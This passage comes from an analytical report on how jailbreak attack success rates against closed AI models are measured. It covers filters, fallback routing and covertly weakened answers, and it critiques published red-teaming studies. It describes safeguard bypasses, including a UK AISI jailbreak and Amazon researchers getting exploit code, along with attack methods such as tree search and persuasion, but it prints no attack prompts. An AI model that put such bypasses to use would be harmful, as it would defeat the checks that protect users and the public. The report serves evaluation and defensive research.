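(No attempt succeeded against the older Mythos Preview in either condition.)

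The safeguards prevented a smaller share of successful attacks on more resistant models. We would expect this if the attacks that beat a strong model are also hard for a filter to recognise. On Opus 4.8 with thinking on, the safeguards prevented 70% of successes. The same rate on Mythos 5 would have reduced successes from 36 to about 11 in 8,000 attempts, but about 33 remained.

This is stronger evidence than Xin and colleagues' pass rates because it uses successful attacks on several models. However, the few successes against Mythos 5 came from only 8 to 11 scenarios, so chance could have affected the 9% figure considerably. Anthropic may also have used somewhat different safeguards for different models. The attacker had trained on earlier models, including Sonnet 4.6, which raises that model's rates.

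A filter can also become less effective on a new model for technical reasons. A linear probe is specific to one model, so the provider has to train a new one for each new model. A more capable model may be better at following disguised requests and writing disguised answers. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so a classifier that stays small while the model it guards improves could miss more of them.

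Anthropic relied partly on tests of another model to assess Fable 5's safeguards. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task, and no universal jailbreak. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. At the public competition's success rate, 2,000 attempts would produce an average of 0.04 successes, so the private result is weak evidence that the safeguards work equally well on Fable 5.

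### Who can run these tests

A developer can switch off the filters on its own closed model, but an outside tester needs special access. Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of Mythos 5 to test the model's capabilities. Separately, it let UK AISI attack the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Within a few hours, UK AISI found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about topics such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete long tasks reliably.

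UK AISI said these findings were interim and not comparable with its tests of other safeguards. Another outside tester, whom Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful compliance with single requests. The two results are compatible because UK AISI developed its own attack, while the other tester used known ones.

Outsiders can't check that the two forms of a model differ only in their filters, that the developer tried equally hard to break both, or that the judge made similar errors on each. Sharma and colleagues also left out some details of their method for security reasons. The developer also chooses which results to publish, and may report capability without filters and resistance with them, as Anthropic mostly did for cybersecurity. An institute with access to both forms could fill this gap by running the same attacks on each and publishing both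 success rates, without revealing the attacks.

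## Filters that reroute requests or change without a new model name

A provider can change what a tester measures without renaming the model. In the two months after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made a hidden safeguard visible, added a cybersecurity classifier, retrained the biology classifier and chose a different fallback model for biology. Developers requested the model as "claude-fable-5" throughout.

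### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback |
| June 11 | A visible fallback replaces a hidden safeguard against frontier AI development |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model |
| July 1 | The model returns with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| August 6 | The retrained biology classifier goes live on Anthropic's own platforms |
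| By August 7 | Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology |

At launch, Anthropic had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which here means extracting a model's capabilities to train a competing one. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests and users saw a notice. According to the company's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

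A fourth safeguard, which users couldn't see, covered frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It could do this by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

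Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers objected within hours, because users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8, with a reason given for each refusal on the API. Willison also reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard: people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Anthropic lists the change under June 11 in its revised system card. It suspended the model the next day, so the visible version can't have handled many requests before July.

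Jailbreak tests rarely cover training infrastructure, so the hidden safeguard probably affected few of them. But if a provider used the same methods for biology, testers couldn't correct for it, because the stop code would be normal and the response would name Fable 5. A judge would probably count a vague or faulty answer as a failed attack, and the tester would credit the model with resistance that came from the intervention. Without a count of affected requests, the tester also couldn't put bounds on the attack success rate for the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues' method for finding silent updates wouldn't help, because its one-letter requests would be unlikely to trigger such an intervention.

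On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to restrict access for foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. On July 1, Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

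The new cybersecurity classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure comes from replaying that technique, so it doesn't cover any others.

The figure also counts blocked requests, whether or not the user still gets help. In the apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration, which is one reason the company considers the bypass minor. If Opus 4.8's own safeguards let the request through, the user would still get the help. A tester who counted only Fable 5's answers would then see a large improvement, while one who counted every answer from the deployed system might see none.

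The biology classifier changed next. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the new version went live on August 6 in Anthropic's apps and developer platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. Two testers using Fable 5 on August 7, one through Anthropic and the other through Google Cloud, may therefore have faced different filters.

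When Anthropic announced the new classifier on August 7, it named Opus 5 as the fallback for flagged biology requests but didn't say when that switch took place. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Biology tests run in June and late August could therefore differ in both the filter and the fallback model, even though Anthropic announced no change to Fable 5.

### Blocks in the app and through the API

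When a request is flagged, Anthropic's apps by default switch the conversation to a fallback model, where it stays until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so material left over from earlier attempts could trigger a block on a harmless message.

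The API does the opposite by default, returning a refusal to a flagged request unless the developer has asked for fallback. Bricken and colleagues stress that developers must ask for it in every request, because there is no account-wide switch. On the same day, the same attack could get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app and an empty reply through the API, and only the answer could count as a success.

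A developer using fallback can name up to three models or accept Anthropic's default, which selects a model according to the subject. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model and may change it, so a tester who wants repeatable results should name the fallback model. Even then, the API returns the original refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit. A large test sent quickly may therefore record more blocks and fewer fallback answers than the same test sent slowly.

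Streaming, in which the API sends text as the model writes it, can also change the answer. If a filter stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the text Fable 5 has already written. The judge then reads one answer by two models, and either could have written the harmful part. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model answers from the beginning.

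What Anthropic calls sticky routing can change which model a multi-turn attack reaches. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they have fallback turned on. An adaptive attack that continues after a block may therefore be attacking Opus 4.8, even though every request specifies Fable 5. These later responses don't contain the usual marker of a switch, because no model declined a request on that turn, so the tester has to check the usage record, which lists every model that ran. The API recognises a conversation by a hash (a short code computed from its earlier content), so if an attack tries several continuations of one flagged conversation, the API may reroute all of them.

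The number of refusal categories in the documentation has also grown, from three at launch to five. One new category covers frontier AI development, and the other, "general_harms", covers any other area of Anthropic's usage policy. In June, a tester could reasonably assume that a refusal to help with fraud came from the model, but now the tester has to check the category first.

### Different rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

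Two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, also use fallback, but the rules differ by subject. The table shows which model answers a flagged request, according to the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Subject of the flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5 and 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
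| Biology | No fallback | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | No such classifier | Opus 5 | An Opus model |

Opus 5 has biology safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. On both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers block attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback.

These rules make it hard to compare Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 on biology while fallback is on, because Opus 5 supplies some of the answers in both tests. Suppose a tester sends 100 biology attacks to Opus 5 and gets harmful help with 10. The classifiers on Opus 5.5 flag 60 of the same attacks, including 6 of those 10, and Opus 5.5 refuses the other 40. If Opus 5 answers the flagged attacks as it did before, the measured success rate for Opus 5.5 is 6%, even though Opus 5 wrote all six harmful answers. With fallback off, the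 rate is 0%, but the test doesn't show how Opus 5.5 would have answered the 60 flagged attacks.

Filtering can also depend on the account. Anthropic writes that its work on refining these safeguards includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list the signals. A long-standing business customer and a tester with a new account may therefore face different filters.

Approved security teams can get fewer restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to the Opus help page, Opus 5.5 isn't available in this programme, but *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a later model, lists Opus 5.5 as included. One of the two pages is probably out of date, so testers should save a dated copy of the documentation they rely on.

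In the benchmark table on the product page, one model name can cover two systems. Most of the Opus 5.5 scores are with safeguards on, but those for two cybersecurity tests and one protein-design test are without them. In the same three rows, the Fable 5.2 column contains scores for Mythos 5.2, the restricted version. Anthropic labels these exceptions, but anyone who copied only the numbers would credit Fable 5.2 with abilities that its filters keep from most users. On one set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, which suggests that the filters had little effect there.

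### Evaluators who could not fully test Fable 5

Fable 5's filters also interfered with tests of the model's capabilities. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate the model before its suspension. Some included Opus 4.8's answers in the score, some counted refusals as failures, and some separated the two models' work.

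| Test | Share of tasks flagged | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Score counting refusals as failures | Score on tasks Fable 5 did alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% | 64.9 | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 53% | – | – |
| Vals Index | – | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | – | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

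Vals AI produced the two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. A chart in the article shows a 100% fallback rate on another benchmark, ProgramBench.

We can infer more from the two GPQA scores than the article does. If they come from the same run, the 37.6-point gap between them consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. In that case, Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4% because it answered 55.6% correctly, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was at least 89%. Counting refusals as failures moved it from second place to 94th, a drop that reflects its filters much more than its knowledge of science.

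The figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, are slightly inconsistent. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. If Opus 4.8 took over in 35% of tasks, the combined rate should be about 21.0%. The published rate of 22.0% implies that it took over in only about 15%, so the evaluators may have counted the tasks in two different ways. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer.

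The benchmark questions were undisguised and mostly harmless, so these fallback rates don't estimate how often a filter would catch jailbreaks. A filter would probably flag openly harmful requests more often, but it might miss carefully disguised ones. The rates do show that Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to jailbreak tests that concentrate on science or security, where blocks are likely to affect a large part of the results.

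Refusals also make a system look worse on capability tests and better on jailbreak tests. An evaluator who sees a leading model in 94th place will look for an explanation. But an attack success rate near zero may get less scrutiny because it is the result the provider hopes for, even when the filter produced it.

Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because this would have exposed its private questions. Jailbreak testers similarly give Anthropic a copy of every attack they send. Anthropic promises not to train new Claude models on this traffic, but it uses the data to defend against new jailbreaks. If an attack works one month and fails the next, the first test may have helped Anthropic improve the filter.

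### Google's settings and OpenAI's routing

Google gives testers more control over part of its filtering. A tester can measure the effect of Gemini's adjustable filters without Google's help by sending the same attacks with the filters on and off. To compare two generations of Gemini, the tester should set the same threshold for both, because the defaults have changed. Some of Google's protections always stay on, so turning off the adjustable filters doesn't fully isolate the model.

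Anthropic's documentation for these models describes no equivalent setting for ordinary developers. Turning off fallback changes what happens to flagged requests, but the classifier still flags the same ones.

Testers of OpenAI's models have to allow for rerouting, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, and for restrictions on accounts with suspicious activity. If a tester sends all the attacks on an old model before those on its successor, the earlier attacks may lead to tighter restrictions on the account by the time the successor is tested. Mixing the two sets of requests in random order would spread this effect across both models but wouldn't remove it.

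### What to record

For a jailbreak result to be useful later, the tester needs to store the following with every attempt:

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Date | The time of the request, and a dated copy of the provider's documentation |
| Interface | The app, the provider's own API or the cloud platform, and whether streaming or batch mode was on |
| Settings | The system prompt, temperature, filter thresholds, fallback models and any special access the account has |
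| Stop code | The original code and category, even if the category is blank |
| Answering model | Every model that ran, in order, as well as the one requested |

The same testing software can produce different test conditions on different platforms. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the documentation for its Inspect tool, the fallback option works only on Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. A tester who moved a script from Anthropic's API to Google Cloud and missed the warning would no longer be measuring a system with fallback, but one that blocks flagged requests. The success rate could fall even if the model and its classifiers were identical.

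For single-request attacks, one run with a named fallback model can provide both rates a tester needs. Counting harmful answers from either model gives the deployed system's success rate. Counting only the requested model's harmful answers gives the rate with fallback off, and the flagged share then sets the upper bound on that model's own rate. For attacks over several turns, the tester needs a separate run with fallback off, because a fallback changes the rest of the conversation.

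## Tests of successive closed models through an API

In 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) tested three Anthropic models through an API with the provider's filters in place, the kind of access most outsiders have. In the revised version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacks succeeded three times as often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, as against its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco attributes part of that gap to differences in how often each model declined to reply. But the filters may have caused many of the missing replies, in which case the results are weaker evidence about the models themselves.

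### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

The test used 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote four types of attack. Tree search and iterative refinement adapt to the target model's replies. Persuasion rewords each goal once, for example by appealing to authority, and doesn't adapt to the reply. Static obfuscation disguises each goal in six fixed ways.

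During the attacks, a scoring program flagged responses that looked harmful. Five judges, each a model from a different company, then assessed every flagged response. Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five judged the response harmful. The success rates are shares of attempts:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
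| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of these | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative refinement (part of the goals) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Only tree search and persuasion covered every goal on all three models, with 15,652 attempts per model. Chance can't explain the differences on these two attacks, because the standard error of each combined rate is at most about 0.3 percentage points, even allowing for the two attempts per goal.

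The study's totals are much less comparable, because the models faced different attacks. Franco counts almost as many successes against Fable 5.1 (1,282) as against Opus 4.8 (1,315), but 70% of the 66,954 attempts on Opus 4.8 were static attacks that hardly ever worked. The overall success rates, 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, are just as misleading because they exaggerate the difference. Iterative refinement is also hard to compare, since it covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. Franco calls Fable 5's 4.70% a lower bound. The number of successes is a lower bound, but the rate may not be, because the untested subcategories could have had a lower success rate.

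The three models were weak on different subjects. On the two matched attacks, Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 26.7% of attempts about phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of those about developing exploits, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1's weakest subject was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5's was misinformation, at 21.7%. The tree-search success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, although the overall rate rose.

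Filters are the most likely reason for the Fable models' results on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* lists exploit development among the activities the company expects to block on Fable 5, even though security professionals do this legitimately. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, refused slightly fewer malicious coding requests than Opus 4.8 when Anthropic tested both without additional safeguards. The fall in the cybersecurity rate from 9.24% for Opus 4.8 to 0.28% for Fable 5 is therefore poor evidence that the newer model is better at refusing.

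Cybersecurity doesn't explain the whole ranking. Without that category, the success rates calculated from the published counts are about 5.4% for Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Fable 5 and 8.9% for Fable 5.1.

### Stricter and looser judging

Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so it is possible to see how the rates on the two matched attacks change with the number of judges who must agree:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
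|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Fable 5.1 has the highest if at least three judges must agree, but Opus 4.8 does if one or two are enough.

One judge accounts for much of the effect of the stricter rules. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled only 20.0% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58.3% to 66.5%. A four-vote rule therefore usually requires all four of the other judges to agree, and a five-vote rule excludes any response that Gemini doesn't label harmful.

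The reversal under the looser rules may come from a change in which model scored the responses. In the tree searches on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Qwen3.7 Max scored responses during the attack. For Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored its own results. The published confirmation rates imply that Qwen3.7 Max flagged about 1,230 responses from Opus 4.8 and the attacker model flagged about 730 from Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 54% of the flagged Opus 4.8 responses and 94% of the flagged Fable 5.1 responses.

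The second scorer may have been stricter, passing on only the clearest cases. If so, it could also have missed real successes, because the judges saw only the responses it flagged. Fable 5.1's tree-search rate may then be too low compared with the other two models' rates. Fable 5.1's responses may also have been more clearly harmful, which would fit the persuasion results. In the persuasion tests, the same scorer was used for all three models, and the panel still confirmed 72% of Fable 5.1's flagged responses, compared with about 55% for the others.

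The figures in Franco's study changed with the panel of judges. The first version, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and used three judges, of whom two had to agree. Its combined rates for tree search and persuasion were 7.6% and 3.3%, compared with 5.8% and 2.7% under the later panel. The attempt counts are the same in both versions, so the responses presumably are too.

Franco later found that one of the three original judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged responses, so in practice a response needed only one more vote. Qwen3.7 Max was on that panel and also scored responses during the attacks. If it was the lenient judge, its votes mostly repeated its own earlier verdicts. With either panel, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded less than half as often as attacks on Opus 4.8, so that comparison depends much less on the judges than the absolute rates do.

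### Empty replies

Many attempts drew no reply at all. Opus 4.8 returned a non-empty response to 91.0% of the matched attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Since an empty reply can't be harmful, Franco recalculated the success rates over answered attempts only:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
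| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The tree-search rates become much closer, while the persuasion rates stay far apart. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better under tree search largely because it declined more often, and that the three models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion. Under this interpretation, an empty reply is the model's own decision not to engage.

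Anthropic's documentation supports a different reading. Anthropic says that a refusal by the model usually arrives as text, while a block by Fable 5's classifiers arrives as an empty response. Such a block would look the same as one of Franco's empty replies to someone who stored only the text.

Franco reports no stop codes, refusal categories or fallback settings, so we can't tell from the published results which reading is right. The requests also went through another company's gateway, which could have dropped the codes or added its own blocks. Franco lists as a limitation that the study doesn't model output filters and other production safeguards. But Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's API, so they would have applied to any request sent there, whether or not the tester meant to include them.

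Fallback was probably off, since that is the API's default. If it had been on, Opus 4.8 would have answered the flagged cybersecurity requests, and Fable 5's rate in that category would very likely have been higher than 0.28%, since Opus 4.8's was 9.24%.

If every empty reply was a filter block, each model's own success rate lies between its measured rate and that rate plus the share of empty replies. Franco doesn't calculate these ranges, but they follow from the published figures. The answered shares for the separate attacks come from comparing the two versions of each rate:

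| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks | 5.8–14.8% | 2.7–46.6% | 8.2–31.8% |
| Tree search | 8.5–24.4% | 5.0–53.5% | 8.8–36.2% |
| Persuasion | 3.0–5.2% | 0.4–39.7% | 7.6–27.3% |

The combined ranges all overlap, so the three models can't be ranked by robustness. Fable 5 could be the most or the least robust. For tree search, even the lower limits are uncertain, because a block may have changed the rest of the search.

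Persuasion gives one firmer result. Fable 5.1 complied with more of its persuasion prompts than Opus 4.8 did, whatever caused the empty replies. Opus 4.8 answered about 98% of those attempts, so its own rate can't be much above 5%, while Fable 5.1's can't be below 7.6%. The result also doesn't depend on how strict the panel was. Counting every flagged response as harmful would give about 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 10.6% for Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.8's empty replies could close only about two points of that gap.

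Fable 5.1 is probably weaker than Fable 5 against these persuasion prompts, although the bounds alone don't establish it because the two models' ranges overlap. For Fable 5's own rate to reach even 7.6%, the model would have to comply with about 18% of the attempts that drew no reply, compared with 0.7% of those it answered. Persuasion succeeded at most 7.0% of the time against Opus 4.8 in any of the ten categories.

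The convergence under tree search is harder to interpret. Franco describes the persuasion gap as a difference among prompts that all three models answered, but the published rates use each model's own answered attempts, and these sets may differ widely. If Fable 5's classifiers removed most of the cybersecurity attacks, its 9.7% comes mainly from other subjects, while Opus 4.8's 10.1% includes cybersecurity. Similar rates on different mixes of subjects don't show that the models are equally robust. Each tree search attempt also consists of many prompts, and Franco doesn't explain how an attempt is counted if only some of its prompts drew a reply.

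### How many of the empty replies could be filter blocks

The assumption that every empty reply was a filter block is also questionable, because there were too many empty replies. Cybersecurity and physical safety (which includes dangerous instructions and drugs) are the closest of Franco's categories to the subjects of Fable 5's launch classifiers. Based on the published rates and counts, these two categories contain about 1,600 of the 7,826 goals, or 20%, but 43.9% of the attempts on Fable 5 got an empty reply. Even if the classifiers had blocked every attempt in both categories, more than half of the empty replies would have come from other subjects.

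The classifiers may have blocked requests outside their intended subjects. Anthropic had made the biology classifier very broad at launch, and prompts written by an attacker model can be long and mix several topics. Some of the model's own refusals may also have arrived empty, which seems possible based on the guide by Bricken and colleagues. A low token limit could be another cause, because Fable 5 always reasons before it answers and the reasoning counts toward the limit, which can leave no room for an answer.

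If filter blocks occurred only in the two categories closest to the announced classifiers, and the model itself produced all the other empty replies, Fable 5's own rate on the two attacks combined would lie between 2.7% and about 23%. This range is half as wide as the original but still includes the other two models' measured rates. There is less reason to narrow the range by subject for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's later documentation has a refusal category for general harms.

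Franco could resolve most of this by resending a random sample of the persuasion prompts directly to Anthropic's API and storing the stop code and category each time. The results would show which empty replies came from classifiers. For Fable 5, they would only be approximate, because Anthropic has changed the filters since June.

### A different attacker and a later date

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round and Fable 5.1 in a second round some months later. The attacker was a version of Qwen3-32B in the first round and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B in the second. A better attacker would raise the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 even if the model were no weaker than Fable 5.

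Franco gives three reasons to think that the attacker explains only part of the gap. The first is that a better attacker should help about equally with every attack, but the gap between the Fable models is large for persuasion and, among answered attempts, "exactly zero" for tree search. The study's table contradicts the tree search figure, with 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A better attacker also probably wouldn't help equally with every attack. A persuasion attack depends on one prompt, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more than in a tree search, which can recover from a poor start.

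Franco also points out that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet the child-safety rate nearly halved under tree search. Something besides the attacker must have changed, but this doesn't show how much the attacker contributed to the results on other subjects. Franco sees the fall as evidence that targeted fixes work, but a new filter could have had the same effect, and the study doesn't distinguish the two.

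The third reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and origin, which makes a huge difference in skill less likely. However, successive models of similar size can still differ considerably, as the Gemma and Qwen results showed for refusals. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its magnitude, which seems fair.

According to Franco, rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but this would have worked better in June, because a rerun now would change the filters as well as the attacker. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and frontier models* (2026) dates the first report to 15 June, so Franco almost certainly tested Fable 5 in the few days before its suspension, when it still had its original classifiers.

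Running both attackers against Fable 5.1 in the same week would be a cleaner test. The older attacker is an open-weight model, so Franco can still use it, and any difference between the two success rates would be due to the attacker alone. For persuasion, sending the June prompts to Fable 5.1 unchanged would be enough. Replaying saved attacks made newer Gemma models look too resistant because a search had fitted those attacks to older models. The persuasion prompts don't have this problem, since the attacker wrote them without seeing any replies.

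The following table sorts Franco's main comparisons by how well they support claims about deployed systems and about models:

| Comparison | Deployed systems | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, both attacks | Fable 5 at launch was clearly harder to jailbreak | Order not identified |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, tree search | Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak, but the attacker and scorer had changed | Order not identified |
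| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, persuasion | Fable 5.1 was much easier to jailbreak, partly perhaps because of the new attacker | Fable 5.1 is probably weaker |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, persuasion | Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak, with the same reservation | Fable 5.1 is weaker unless the new attacker explains the gap |

The claims about deployed systems apply to the API without fallback. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 would have answered many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, so Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 might have been smaller there.

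### Eight multimodal models over two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of models from four providers, using human judges. The researchers, from the data company Appen, had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. The researchers sent every prompt to each model through its official API, as a single message with no follow-up.

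People then rated how harmful each response was on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written it. They gave 82,256 ratings in total. The attack success rate in this study is the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so it includes responses that people rated only "mildly harmful", which the scale defines as having a minor, negligible impact. The published counts also allow a stricter measure that starts at "moderately harmful":

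| Older and newer model | Any harm | At least moderate harm | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

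Ford and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI and Anthropic models became more vulnerable, while the Mistral and Alibaba models improved slightly. The conclusion about OpenAI depends on counting mild harm. GPT-5 received "mildly harmful" ratings more than three times as often as GPT-4o and "moderately harmful" ratings slightly more often, but the share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5.

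Anthropic's rate rises on both measures, but on the stricter one each company's rate changes by only 2.5 points. That could be chance, because there are only 726 prompts and several ratings of one response are not independent results.

The overall rates also hide opposite changes for text and images. For GPT models, the success rate of prompts with images rose from 9% to 27%, while that of text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%. A text-only test would have shown a small improvement. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o, but they don't fit the published rating counts.)

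The raters also changed between the two generations. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and one of the paper's statistical models includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. A stricter second group could make the newer models look worse, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the Mistral and Alibaba rates fell. Still, raters disagreed most often about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, which is where most of the increase for OpenAI and Anthropic occurred. Having the second group rate a sample of the older responses would show how much the change of raters mattered.

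Ford and colleagues include default refusals (generic replies such as "I can't help with that") in the lowest harm rating. They warn that a low harm score may come from frequent refusals rather than safer answers. GPT-4o gave default refusals most of the time, and GPT-5 almost never did. Raters judged 73% of GPT-5's responses to be harmless answers that engaged with the prompt.

Leaving out these refusals would reverse the result for OpenAI. Among the remaining ratings, the share above "not at all harmful" falls from 51.8% for GPT-4o to 26.7% for GPT-5. For Anthropic, the share still rises, from 12.2% to 19.4%. Excluding refusals makes GPT-4o look worse because it removes prompts the model handled safely. If the model wrote those refusals itself, they are part of its resistance to jailbreaks and should be counted in the denominator.

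Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see a provider's moderation layers through an API, so they can't attribute changes in behaviour to particular mechanisms. A generic refusal could be the model's own output or a filter's standard notice. Their results therefore apply to deployed systems, as tested with these prompts and rated by these two groups of people.

The changes may not hold for the models themselves if many of the older models' refusals were filter blocks. For Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5's own rate would match the 19.1% measured for Sonnet 4.5 only if about two thirds of its default refusals were blocks that hid harmful answers. That seems unlikely, so the rise in mild or greater harm probably reflects a change in the model, if the two groups of raters were equally strict. For OpenAI, the increase would disappear if just 12% of GPT-4o's refusals were such blocks, so the conclusion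 about its models is much weaker.

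## Comparisons across providers

Systems from two companies differ in more than their models and filters. Each company writes its own usage policy, sets its own defaults and system prompts, decides which accounts get more or less access, and chooses which subjects its filters cover. It also decides how long to keep customers' prompts, which affects what a tester is willing to send.

Suppose providers A and B are equally hard to jailbreak, and each would have a success rate of 10% in a fair test of 1,000 attacks. Any one of these differences would make A look safer:

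| What differs | What happens in the test | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 200 requests are on subjects that B permits, and B answers them all | 10% | 28% |
| Default settings | B's adjustable filter, which would stop half of the successes, is off by default | 10% | 20% |
| System prompt | The tester uses B's API but A's app, where a hidden prompt halves the number of harmful answers | 5% | 10% |
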